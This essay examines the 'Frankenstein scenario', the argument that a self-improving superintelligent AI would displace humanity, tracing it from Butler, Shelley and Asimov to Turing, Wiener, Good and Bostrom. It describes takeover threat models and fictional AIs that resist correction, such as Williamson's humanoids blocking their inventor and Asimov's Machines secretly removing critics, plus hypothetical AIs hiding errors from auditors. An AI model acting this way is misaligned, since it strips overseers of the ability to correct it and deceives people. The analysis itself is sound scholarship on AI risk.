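# The Frankenstein scenario: the argument that a self-directing superintelligent AI would displace humanity

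## What the scenario claims and how its parts fit together

The Frankenstein scenario is the claim that a machine that improved itself far beyond human ability, and acted on goals its makers did not control, would replace humanity as the dominant power on Earth. The machine's goals would then determine whether people lived well, lived badly or died out.

The English writer Samuel Butler put a version of the idea in a newspaper letter in 1863, and the statistician I. J. Good gave it its modern form in 1965 with the "intelligence explosion", in which each machine helps to design a better one. Opinions on it still differ widely. *The Problem* (2024), by research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, argues that smarter-than-human AI will bring an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds it this decade. *Will malign AI agents control the future?*,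 by the research group AI Impacts, finds a substantial risk but no argument that is "strongly compelling". The science fiction writer Ted Chiang told National Geographic, "I don't find the argument plausible in the slightest."

People who disagree this much may not be disagreeing about the same thing, because the claim has several parts:

1. Machines can exceed human ability.
2. Self-improvement can carry them far beyond it.
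3. Such a machine would direct itself.
4. Its abilities would let it override humans.
5. Humanity's fate would therefore depend on the machine's goals.

### What "superintelligence" means

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to settle the term's meaning. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used the best human brains as the standard and counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. The definition leaves open what the mind is made of and whether it is conscious. Companies and science as a whole can do things that no individual can, but they do not qualify because they are not single intellects. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom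 (2003) also ruled out the chess computer Deep Blue because it was clever in only one narrow domain.

This definition doesn't include goals. A superintelligence could in principle do nothing until someone asked it a question, so premise 3 needs its own support.

### If a premise fails

The scenario fails if machines cannot exceed human ability, whatever other harm they do. But it may require less ability than Bostrom's definition suggests. AI Impacts requires only systems that are each more capable than a human at many economically valuable tasks, including strategic decisions. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists the premises of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who requires superiority only at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering, persuasion and political or military strategy. A machine with large gaps in its abilities could meet either standard.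 The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says in National Geographic that machine intelligence is developing so unevenly that there may never be a single moment when it reaches the human level.

Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, distinguishes a hard takeoff, which is a swift and radical break, from a soft takeoff, in which fairly stable machines improve by increments. If self-improvement stalls or goes slowly, the change from human-level machines to superintelligence would be a soft takeoff. In the *Superintelligence FAQ*'s imaginary timeline for the slow case, machines reach average human intelligence in 2070, Einstein's level in 2120 and an IQ of 340 in 2190. For the first fifty years, some people would still be smarter than the machines, and humanity could use that time to repeatedly test the programming and build institutions for cooperation. Without the self-improvement premise (premise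 2), humanity would have more warning but could still be displaced, and neither AI Impacts' version of the argument nor Carlsmith's includes that premise.

If the machine does not direct itself, it is a tool, and its power belongs to whoever commands it. Most people might still end up under someone's control. Bostrom listed among the risks that the builders might make a superintelligence that served only themselves or whoever had commissioned it. But that would be a human tyranny strengthened by AI, and the remedies are largely political.

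If a machine with bad goals cannot override humans, it is a dangerous product that people can switch off and repair. Bostrom thought humans were unlikely to keep this control, because the first superintelligence might well be "unrivalled", able to kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference.

Premise 5 follows from the other four only if we also assume that very intelligent machines can have different goals. If all sufficiently intelligent minds reached the same moral view, the outcome would not depend on how people had built them. Bostrom granted that a superintelligence could reason about ethics better than people do, but held that its designers would still have to supply its original motives. Working out what is right does not by itself make a mind want to do it. The premise would also need rewording if many machines held one another in check, since humanity's fate would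 then depend on the balance between them.

### Three senses of self-direction

In its weakest sense, self-direction means working without step-by-step instructions, as commercial AI agents do every day. When a person tells an agent to repair a program, the agent decides which files to open and which tests to run.

A stronger sense of self-direction is choosing one's own instrumental goals, which an agent wants because they help with something else. A machine told to raise a company's profits might decide on its own that it needs more computers or should hide a mistake from the auditors. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, considers AIs that act towards given goals the most likely to go rogue. On that account, a human can supply the goal, and the trouble can come entirely from how the AI pursues it.

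In the strongest sense, a self-directing AI has final goals, meaning goals it pursues for their own sake, that go against its makers' wishes. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. Its programmers may have given it that goal by mistake, so it need not have invented the goal or rebelled against anything. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* describes a subtler route called goal misgeneralization, in which a system develops goals that match the intended ones perfectly in training but differ from them once it is deployed.

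The premises do not all require the same sense of self-direction. Premise 1 requires none, because a program that only answers questions could outdo every living scientist. A fast cycle of self-improvement requires the weakest sense, because a cycle that waits for human instructions at each step moves at human speed. To override humanity on its own initiative, a machine would have to pursue power or survival as an instrumental goal. Premise 5 requires the strongest sense, because if the makers could rewrite the machine's final goals whenever they disliked the results, humanity's fate would depend on the makers.

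If an AI agent works alone for a week, that is good evidence that it is self-directing in the weakest sense, but very little evidence that it would keep a goal its makers wanted to remove.

### Forms of displacement, kinds of domination

Displacement, the loss of humanity's dominant place, could take three forms. One is extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes how extinction could happen as a side effect of "prepotent" AI, roughly AI that would transform the world in ways humans could not stop. People can survive only in a narrow range of physical, chemical and biological conditions, and most possible states of the Earth fall outside it. A system that kept changing the planet for its own purposes, without trying to preserve those conditions, would probably make it uninhabitable for people eventually.

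Another form is subjection, in which people survive under the machine's control. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) includes a fictional example, the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which an AI imprisons humanity to end conflict. The remaining form is a gradual loss of influence, which requires no conquest. The Future of Life Institute's *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* describes one way this could happen, with humans losing power as AI becomes part of the economy and politics.

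Domination can also be classified by how the ruling machine regards the people it rules. It is benign if the machine cares about human welfare, like the philanthropic superintelligence that Bostrom hoped would end disease and poverty. It is indifferent if the machine does not care either way, as in the standard example of a paperclip maker that turns the Earth into factories to make paperclips. It is hostile if the machine aims to harm humans, as in the *Terminator* films.

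These labels describe the machine's motive and do not guarantee the result. Colossus means well, and so do the robots in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), whose mission is "to serve man, to obey, and to guard men from harm". According to an essay on the Aberystwyth University website, they take this mission so literally that they are ready to tranquillize people permanently, or lobotomize them, for the sake of general happiness.

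Extinction also does not require hostility. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill all or almost all humans by whether anyone intended it. Four pathways involve intent, by a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself, and the fifth involves no intent to kill. Only one of the five is therefore the murderous machine familiar from films. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) opens with the same point, under a heading that calls "Will AI Hate Humanity?" the wrong question.

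### Why Frankenstein

The name comes from Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, in which a young scientist, Victor Frankenstein, brings an artificial man to life, finds him hideous and runs away. When they meet again on an Alpine glacier, the creature points out that Victor has made him "more powerful than thyself" (Project Gutenberg's text of the first edition). He asks for a mate, promising that the two of them will leave human society for good. Victor agrees and begins the work, but then reconsiders.

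Those second thoughts closely resemble the modern argument. Victor does not know what dispositions the new being will have. She will probably be able to think and reason, so she "might refuse to comply with a compact made before her creation". The pair might have children, and "a race of devils" could make the existence of the human species "a condition precarious and full of terror". Victor tears the unfinished body to pieces while the creature watches from the window. "You are my creator, but I am your master," the creature tells him later that night, and promises to be with him on his wedding night. Victor takes this as a threat to his own life, but the creature kills his bride instead.

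So the novel has a made being that is stronger and more cunning than its maker, with purposes its maker cannot govern, and a danger to the whole species. It lacks premise 2. The creature learns quickly, but he never redesigns himself, and the threat to humanity would have come from breeding. (The closest modern parallel is copying. Bostrom observed that once one artificial mind exists, another costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it.)

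The creature's motive also differs from the paperclip maker's. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," he tells Victor, and adds that happiness would make him virtuous again. SF Encyclopedia's *Frankenstein Monster* likewise describes a gentle soul whom rejection gradually makes monstrous; the films made him wicked from the start. In Shelley's novel, a kinder maker might have prevented the killing. Kindness would not stop the paperclip maker, which does not act out of resentment. Bostrom warned that treating superintelligence as if it were human leads to many misconceptions, and pointed out that a machine could have service to humanity as its highest goal, with no wish to free itself. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in the World Economic Forum's *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine* (2016), judged that robots becoming self-aware and rebelling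 is perhaps the least likely version of the problem.

"Frankenstein scenario" is a loose label with no established author, and other writers have used Shelley's title in different ways. In *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction*, the economic historian Skidelsky (2024) applies the name Frankenstein to the makers, from the mathematician John von Neumann to today's AI billionaires, and doubts that they can guarantee a benevolent machine. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a work on legal personality, traces a line of stories from Shelley's creature to the robots of Karel Čapek and Isaac Asimov, about the fear that humanity is making "successors rather than servants".

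Asimov, who thought the fear mostly foolish, gave it its best-known name. According to another essay from Aberystwyth University, the term "Frankenstein Complex" first appeared in the story "Little Lost Robot" in March 1947, and Asimov later defined it as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". The character who introduces the term is less dismissive, admitting in the line reproduced in Wiktionary's *Frankenstein complex* that the complex "has a certain justification", which is why robots have a First Law forbidding them to harm people. Asimov said he wrote his robot stories to combat the complex, but SF Encyclopedia finds little evidence of it in the robot fiction that other authors published around 1940.

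Asimov argued against the fear by treating a robot as one more artifact, which would have safety rules just as knives have hilts and stairs have banisters. This in effect denies premise 3, and it works as long as the safety rules stay as the engineer designed them. A knife cannot look for a way around its hilt, but Bostrom would reply that a general superintelligence could make its own plans, so "tool" is the wrong word for it.

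A newer complaint is that the image distorts public debate. In a lecture, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) argues that science fiction helped motivate the revival of superintelligence in Bostrom's bestselling 2014 book. Even if it did, an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. The literary scholar Falk (2020) makes a more substantial objection in *Artificial Stupidity*. Falk calls the creature "the first modern superintelligence" and diagnoses a "Frankenstein Syndrome", a fascination with superhuman machines that draws attention away from the stupid ones already in use. Falk's main example was GoogLeNet, a 2014 image-recognition program that sorted every picture into one of 1,000 categories and could not tell when a picture belonged in none of them. Falk wrote that such a program "will never rebel against its human masters". This example is now poor evidence about AI in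 general, since current models write software, plan and use tools.

Falk's literary example, which has lasted better, is Talus, the iron servant of the knight Artegall in Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene*. Talus obeys perfectly and has no mercy. Artegall leaves more and more of the punishing to him, and lets him commit brutalities that Artegall would never have committed in person. Harm of this sort requires none of the five premises, so Falk could be right that it is the more pressing problem even if the Frankenstein scenario is true.

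## Butler and early fiction on machines as humanity's successors, 1863 to 1950

Samuel Butler went to New Zealand in 1859 to farm sheep, and read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* there soon after it was published. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler argued that machines would succeed humanity in "the supremacy of the earth", and that people were already building these successors.

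### The argument of the letter

Butler began by arguing that machines had developed far faster than animals and plants. He traced all machinery back to the lever, which he compared with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of the time.

Butler explained how machines could evolve by adapting Darwin's theory, in which organisms vary, the better-suited ones survive and breed, and small differences add up. He thought machines were selected for their usefulness to people, who copy the designs that serve them and stop making the rest. In his account, the watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He saw the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a vestigial organ, the remnant of a flat base that had once kept the hot pipe from marking the table.

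Butler argued that machines were also gaining "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would be to them what intellect had been to humans. One example from the period is the governor, which holds a steam engine at a steady speed without anyone touching the valve. As this power grew, he wrote, people would become the inferior race, weaker than the machines and worse behaved, since machines would feel no envy, greed or ambition. He thought the outcome was "simply a question of time", because more men every day were already spending their lives tending machinery.

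The argument from speed doesn't show that machines will overtake their inventors, because machines improved quickly only through those inventors' work. Selection by usefulness also seems likely to produce better servants rather than successors. Butler's argument survives this second objection because, in his account, usefulness creates dependence. Each buyer gains from a better engine, nobody decides how much machinery there should be in total, and society ends up unable to do without it.

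In Butler's letter, machines could become dominant without wanting anything. They need to be self-directing only in the weakest sense, that of working without step-by-step instructions, and the displacement is a gradual loss of human influence. People do all the redesigning, so there is no intelligence explosion.

### Why the machines would be kind

Butler thought humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He expected this to leave people better off than in their "present wild state". He reasoned that people generally treat their animals well because they need them, and that machines would likewise need people to fuel and repair them, build new ones and reuse the parts of old ones. He argued that a terrible number of people would die if Britain lost all its animals and its foreign trade, and that machines would fare at least as badly if humanity disappeared.

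A machine ruler that looks after people for the sake of their work is indifferent rather than benign. Its dependence on them would give it a reason to keep a workforce alive, but not to keep everyone alive or to let anyone choose how to live. Similarly, a farmer who needs horses needs only a certain number of fit ones, and when tractors took over the ploughing, farmers stopped keeping most of their horses.

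Butler himself stated the most important limit on his argument that machines would treat people kindly. Machines would depend on people to reproduce only "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed". He thought that day very remote, but machines were already helping to make machines, and people had strong commercial reasons to take this further. If machines could one day mine, build, fuel and repair without human help, they would no longer have Butler's reason to be kind, though they might have another.

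Two of Butler's contemporaries imagined machines that had passed this point, and they disagreed about what would follow. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about evolving machines, describes a talk that the economist Alfred Marshall gave in Cambridge around 1867. Marshall imagined a machine that learned from experience and made slightly varying copies of itself, so that natural selection would act on the copies, and suggested that selection might give them sympathy and moral character. The novelist George Eliot was gloomier. In a chapter published in 1879, Eliot's narrator foresees machines capable of "self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction", which make first the unskilled and then the most intellectual people redundant. Humanity dies out, and the machines carry on their intricate business with no consciousness at all. (Butler thought Eliot had "cribbed" the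 idea from him, though Eliot knew Darwin's work well enough to have reached it alone.)

Butler told his readers that their captivity would be comfortable, but he ended by calling for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. He argued that if anyone said this was impossible, it would prove that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

That last step is clever but too quick. Being unable to give something up shows dependence, but servitude also requires another party that gives the orders or could start giving them. Humanity could not give up wheat without mass starvation, yet wheat does not govern anyone. Butler did see that people can lose the option of switching the machines off long before any machine resists.

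### What *Erewhon* added

As Butler recalled in the *Preface to the Revised Edition* of 1901, he enlarged the letter twice, and it became "The Book of the Machines", three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the novel, a traveller finds a hidden country whose people are horrified by his watch. He translates the learned treatise that had persuaded their ancestors, centuries earlier, to destroy their machinery.

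The treatise answers several objections that the letter passed over. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, reconstructs them one at a time. On consciousness, Butler's philosopher points out that an observer of the young, molten Earth would have denied that minds could ever arise there. That machines have little consciousness now therefore doesn't rule out their having it later. The argument establishes only this possibility, which is all the philosopher needs to recommend caution.

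The philosopher argues that machines can reproduce as a system, with some making one part and others making another, even if no single engine gives birth to another. An ant colony reproduces although most ants never breed, and plants that rely on bees for pollination still have a reproductive system. But if machines breed through people as some plants breed through bees, they still need people, and Butler's original reason for expecting them to treat people kindly still holds.

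The philosopher's most useful argument concerns will. It answers the objection that a steam engine on its rails cannot help going, whereas the driver can stop it whenever he pleases. In *The Machines*, the treatise's concluding chapter, the philosopher replies that the driver "can only please to do so at certain points". The driver stops for signals and obstructions, and he works only because his masters supply food and warmth, just as the engine needs coal and water. Both do what their constitution and circumstances make them do. The philosopher grants that an engine handles emergencies badly, but calls this a difference of degree that improvement will shrink.

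If that is right, nobody can dismiss the takeover scenario just by saying that machines follow causes or instructions, since people follow causes too. But it doesn't follow that a steam engine has goals. To have goals, the engine would have to adjust its behaviour to reach the same result when circumstances changed. A governor does this in one small respect, far less than a driver does.

*Erewhon* also explains why destroying the machines would be hard. Steam had allowed the population to grow, so removing it would be like doubling the population without adding any food. This would get worse the longer people waited, without their noticing: "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly". Most people would accept any arrangement that gave them better food and clothing at a lower price.

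The philosopher repeats the domestication argument almost word for word, but he attributes it to opponents and rejects it. He does not dispute that people might be happier under the machines, but he finds the prospect dishonourable and shrinks from it with as much horror as from the idea that his remote ancestors were not human. A reader of Darwin in 1872 would have noticed that those ancestors were not human, so the philosopher's horror is a poor guide to what will happen. It may still be a good guide to what ought to happen, and modern writers take up that question when they ask whether humans would do well as a superintelligence's pets.

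A second Erewhonian writer argues that machines are part of humans rather than a separate party, calling them "extra-corporeal limbs". A spade lengthens the forearm, a pocket-book holds the memory, and a train is a "seven-leagued foot that five hundred may own at once". The writer worries that machines may make life so easy that human bodies degenerate, and that the rich can afford far more of these limbs than the poor.

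Butler had already published this view of machines as human limbs in an 1865 article, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). There he corrected "a previous correspondent of this paper", in fact himself, who had treated machines as living rivals. The limb view denies that machines direct themselves, so it suits a spade but fits a machine less well the more the machine decides without its owner. In the novel the limb theorist loses the debate, and the Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. Civil wars follow that nearly ruin the country.

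### How far Butler was joking

Samuel Butler seems not to have meant the takeover theory seriously. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called it "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". His purpose in *Erewhon* was to show how easily a little ingenuity could make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was a particular book, which the letter's editors identify as Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which argued from the observable workings of nature to God's government of the world. A month later, in the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler hinted at the same target and described his chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy".

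Butler had a motive for saying so, because reviewers had taken the chapters as mockery of Darwin, whom he admired and was anxious not to offend. He had also kept returning to the idea for nine years, which suggests it was more than a joke. Atmore calls it moot how seriously he expected readers to take it. Monti (2024), in *Automated Futures in Early English Science Fiction*, finds both satire and real speculation, and doubts that Butler meant to start a fight against machinery. If he held either of his two positions in earnest, it was probably the view of machines as limbs. In 1901 he wrote that this view had led him to a biological theory he believed "quite sound", and he made no such claim for the idea of a machine takeover.

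An argument's validity does not depend on its author's sincerity, and later readers took Butler's seriously, including Alan Turing, who cited *Erewhon* in 1951. But as Butler himself recognized, the argument relies on an analogy, that humans will be to machines as horses are to humans, and this has to be argued for. The prediction that machines will treat humans kindly depends on the analogy at least as much as the prediction that machines will dominate them, so a reader who dismisses the prediction of domination has no good reason to be reassured by the prediction of kindness.

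### Revolt, protection and management

Butler said almost nothing about the machines' motives. Three later works of fiction supplied them, each with a different account of what the machines decide for themselves. Each work makes an assumption clear enough to examine, though none is evidence of what will happen, since an author can choose any ending.

*R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which the Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote in 1920 and which appeared in English in 1923, introduced the word "robot". Čapek's robots are artificial people made of living matter, and in a column translated as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996) he complained that people imagined them with metal limbs and insides of wire and cogwheels. A company mass-produces them as cheap, tireless workers, and governments buy them as soldiers. Helena, a visitor who marries the factory's manager, pities them and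 persuades one of the scientists to make some of them more like humans. These robots resent their masters and lead the rest in a revolt that kills every human except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

This is self-direction in the strongest sense, because the robots have final goals that nobody gave them. But Čapek has to add resentment to make them rebel. His unmodified robots want nothing, and the play gives no reason to think that a worker would rebel simply because it was efficient. Čapek's subject was largely human labour. According to *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, an introduction on Seton Hill University's website, he told critics that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

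Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) also tests Butler's reason for expecting machines to treat humans kindly, which was that they would depend on us. The robots cannot reproduce, and the only recipe for making more is a manuscript in the factory. The besieged humans plan to trade it for their lives, until Helena confesses that she has burned it. The robots kill their makers anyway and then discover that they are dying out. Dependence protects people only if the machines understand it and act on it in time. The manager also thinks, too late, of building robots of different colours and languages in every country so that they will never unite.

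In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines called humanoids gain control without resenting people. They act only on their mission to serve, obey and guard people from harm. They take over cooking, driving and building, and forbid dangerous sports and tools. When people object, the humanoids overrule them in the name of preventing harm. Their inventor, Sledge, designed them after a terrible war on his own planet. Fearing that people would turn them back into weapons, he protected their central brain against all human interference. When he sees what they have become, he tries to destroy the central brain, but its protection stops him. The humanoids then operate on Sledge's own brain, which leaves him cheerful.

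The humanoids interpret the final goal they were given rather than inventing a new one. They decide for themselves what counts as harm and when preventing it outweighs the command to obey, and they keep the goal when their maker wants it changed. Sledge gave them both powers with good intentions. Of the three works, this one is closest to the modern argument, since the disaster requires only a badly drafted order and a machine that nobody can correct. The weak point is the assumption that a mind able to run a planet would misunderstand so badly what people want. A defender can answer that the humanoids may understand what people want and override it because they put preventing harm first.

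In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great computers called the Machines manage the world economy, and war and unemployment have ended. Then small errors appear, such as a steel surplus and a delayed canal. The World Co-ordinator suspects sabotage by a society that opposes the Machines, but the robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are making the errors on purpose. They have extended the First Law, Asimov's ban on harming people, from individuals to humanity as a whole. Because humanity would suffer without them, they must first preserve themselves, which they do by gently removing their opponents from positions of influence.

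In Asimov's story, the Machines derive the instrumental goal of self-preservation from a benevolent one. Calvin thinks they keep this secret because knowing it would hurt people's pride. Asimov also described a form of machine-assisted improvement, fifteen years before Good's "intelligence explosion". Mathematicians designed a brain that helped them calculate a better one, and after ten such steps no human could check the Machines' work in detail.

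The Co-ordinator is appalled that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic and social forces it did not understand. That is fair about the past, but people could at least study those forces and argue about them openly, and the forces did not remove critics to protect themselves, as the Machines do. Calvin admits that only the Machines know what the ultimate good of humanity is. She is content to trust them because she trusts the First Law, and the story gives her no other way to check them.

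## Turing, Wiener, Good and Vinge on machines that outgrow their makers, 1948 to 2000

In Samuel Butler's account, machines evolved only because people kept redesigning them. From 1948 a few mathematicians asked whether computers could improve without that help, and by 1959 one of them had concluded that a good enough machine would design its own successor. This was a claim about engineering that didn't depend on Butler's analogy with horses and dogs, and critics could check parts of it against existing programs.

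### Von Neumann's threshold of complexity

Ordinary machines make things simpler than themselves, as a watch factory makes watches. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1948 and 1949 that this rule holds only for fairly simple machines. He thought that automata below a critical size can produce only less complicated automata, so each generation is simpler than the last. Above that size, the process "can become explosive", and each automaton can produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, quotes the main passages.

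The forum post *A passage from McCulloch (1952) that nearly suggests Good's intelligence explosion* reproduces a 1952 text in which the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described a self-reproducing automaton. The automaton consists of a general-purpose computer, an assembling machine and a device that copies tape. A tape holds the instructions for building all three. The computer reads the tape and directs the assembler, which builds a second automaton from parts in its surroundings. The copier then gives the new automaton its own copy of the tape. The assembler builds whatever the tape describes, so if the tape describes an extra component, the offspring will have it and pass it on to their own offspring.

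Butler thought machines would need people until they developed reproductive organs of their own. Von Neumann's scheme showed that such organs were logically possible, which made it easier to imagine machines improving without human help (premise 2). But complexity is not the same as intelligence, and von Neumann had no exact measure of either. The parent automaton also has no way to identify which additions would be useful. If changes to the tape came at random, most would make the offspring worse, and something outside the automaton would still have to select the useful ones.

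### Turing's learning machines

In a 1950 paper, Alan Turing suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) shows how closely he modelled this on evolution. The machine's structure corresponded to hereditary material, changes in the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Turing hoped that this would be faster than evolution, because an intelligent experimenter would not have to wait for the unfit to die. Turing's bibliography listed Butler's "The Book of the Machines".

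In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a 1951 talk to the '51 Society in Manchester, Turing considered what would follow if thinking machines were a genuine possibility. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He concluded that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage, in the way Samuel Butler describes in *Erewhon*.

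Turing's two reasons are good ones for expecting machines to overtake people. A human expert's skill dies with the expert and every student starts again from nothing, whereas a machine could keep what it had learned and pass it on. These reasons support premise 1, that machines can exceed human ability, and go some way towards supporting premise 2. They do not support the last step, from being cleverer to being in control. In a BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing said that people might stay in charge, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but that being outthought would still humble them as a species. He added that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

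Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, dismissed the passages about machines taking control as "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thought Turing was gently mocking people who panic about machines, though with some seriousness. His biographer Andrew Hodges compared him both to the radical poet Percy Shelley and to Frankenstein, with "the proud irresponsibility of pure science". Gonçalves reads the remarks as satire of intellectuals who thought that machines should replace clerks and leave professors alone. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing had divided the people around a computer into masters, who planned its work, and servants, who fed it cards. He expected the computer to replace both, and warned that the masters might protect their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen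 gibberish". Gonçalves adds that Turing imagined individuals owning and educating these machines, which might have spread power more evenly.

Gonçalves has the stronger argument, because Turing returned to the theme every year from 1947 to 1951, which suggests that it was more than an idle joke. On this reading, too, Turing sincerely believed that the machines were possible. But a satire on professors needs only machines that can do a professor's job, so his sentence about machines taking control is the least safe to quote as a forecast.

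His contemporaries objected mostly to premise 1. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in June 1949 that no machine would write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete "on equal terms" in any field of the intellect, and added that a machine's sonnet would be better appreciated by another machine. Wolfe Mays, a philosopher at Manchester, complained in 1952 of the "paradoxical Frankenstein nature of the machine-mind" and wanted a different word, such as "robot", for a device that simulated human activity with nothing corresponding inside. Jefferson and Mays may have been right about feelings, but that would make little difference to the scenario, which depends on whether a machine can outplan people and not on whether it feels anything.

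The physicist Douglas Hartree objected that computers can do only precisely what they are told to do. This objection matters more here because, if it is right, premise 3 fails and the machine remains a tool however clever it becomes. Turing answered that Hartree was describing how people had used computers so far, which did not settle how they could be used. By the end of the decade, people had an actual program to argue about.

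### Wiener on machines that do exactly as they are told

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) challenged the view that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers have not put into it. Wiener also rejected the inference that people could therefore always interfere with a machine and change its course. People had dismissed Butler's predictions because of this inference.

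Wiener's main example was a draughts (checkers) program written by the engineer Arthur Samuel at IBM. A simple game-playing program gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces lost and freedom of movement, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also keeps a record of past games. From time to time it stops playing, works out which weights would best have separated its wins from its losses, and continues with those weights. After ten to twenty hours of this, the draughts program could beat Samuel, who had written every instruction but could not predict how it would play.

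Wiener then argued that people may eventually be able to understand any machine's behaviour, but a fast machine can finish its job before they do, so their criticism comes too late to be of use. Control requires information as well as strength. He compared the operators to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. In the same way, people might have a working off switch and "not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

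Wiener expected machines to follow instructions as literally as the magic in old stories. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that had learned strategy from a war game might sacrifice national survival to win "a nominal victory on points" if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they desire, "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

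Wiener strengthened the part of the argument about control and goals (premises 4 and 5) by arguing that an obedient machine can ruin its owners if it is fast and its instructions are slightly wrong. Such a machine need not be superintelligent, and Wiener thought that for a long time the brain would remain better than the machine at some level. The machine also needs no final goals of its own, because it chooses only the means.

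Wiener's argument was weaker when he compared machines with slaves. He wrote that we want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated their Roman masters. But those slaves had wants of their own before they were enslaved, and a machine need not have any, so the comparison assumes what premise 3 has to establish.

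Samuel replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer has laid down. This is a fair answer to the comparison with slaves, but it doesn't address the bottle factory, where the only original intention is the owner's and the harm comes from the subsidiary ones. Samuel remained unpersuaded and wrote years later, in comments filed as *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation". Wiener told U.S. News & World Report, in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" in people bamboozled by the word "machine".

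### Good's explosion

Turing and Wiener described machines that improve by learning. Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, considered machines that improve because each one designs the next.

Good first described the intelligence explosion at the end of a lecture on artificial neurons at IBM in December 1958, which IBM printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He argued that once a machine is good enough, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", people can set it to designing an even better one, and an "explosion" will clearly occur. Machines will then take over all the problems of science and technology. Good already states premise 5 here, writing that whether the result is "a Utopia or … the extermination of the human race" will depend on how the machines handle the matter, so the important thing is to give them the aim of serving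 human beings.

On the same page, Good suspected that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was near some critical size. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many excellent ones. He therefore favoured simulating intelligence on the ordinary computers of the day, because this would lengthen the transition "and give human beings a chance to adapt". This is an early argument for preferring a slow takeoff to a fast one. He guessed that the transition was twenty years away, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or about thirteen to thirty years.

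### From a lizard to the baby Newton

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to show that the starting point was within reach. A human baby, he observed, is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million were spent in human form. Nature had therefore done nearly all the work before people appeared. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, a creature "totally unable to play draughts". The rest followed in steps:

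1. Given the lizard machine, engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense.
2. A further small percentage increase in cost would reach "the level of the baby Newton and better".
3. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a far larger and more economical one.
4. Science would then advance far faster than it ever had in any field, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

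Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, "for what it is worth". He based his cost estimate on the brain's cortical neurons, which number about ten billion, each with perhaps a hundred branches. He thought the estimate might be too high, because electronic parts would work about a million times as fast as neurons.

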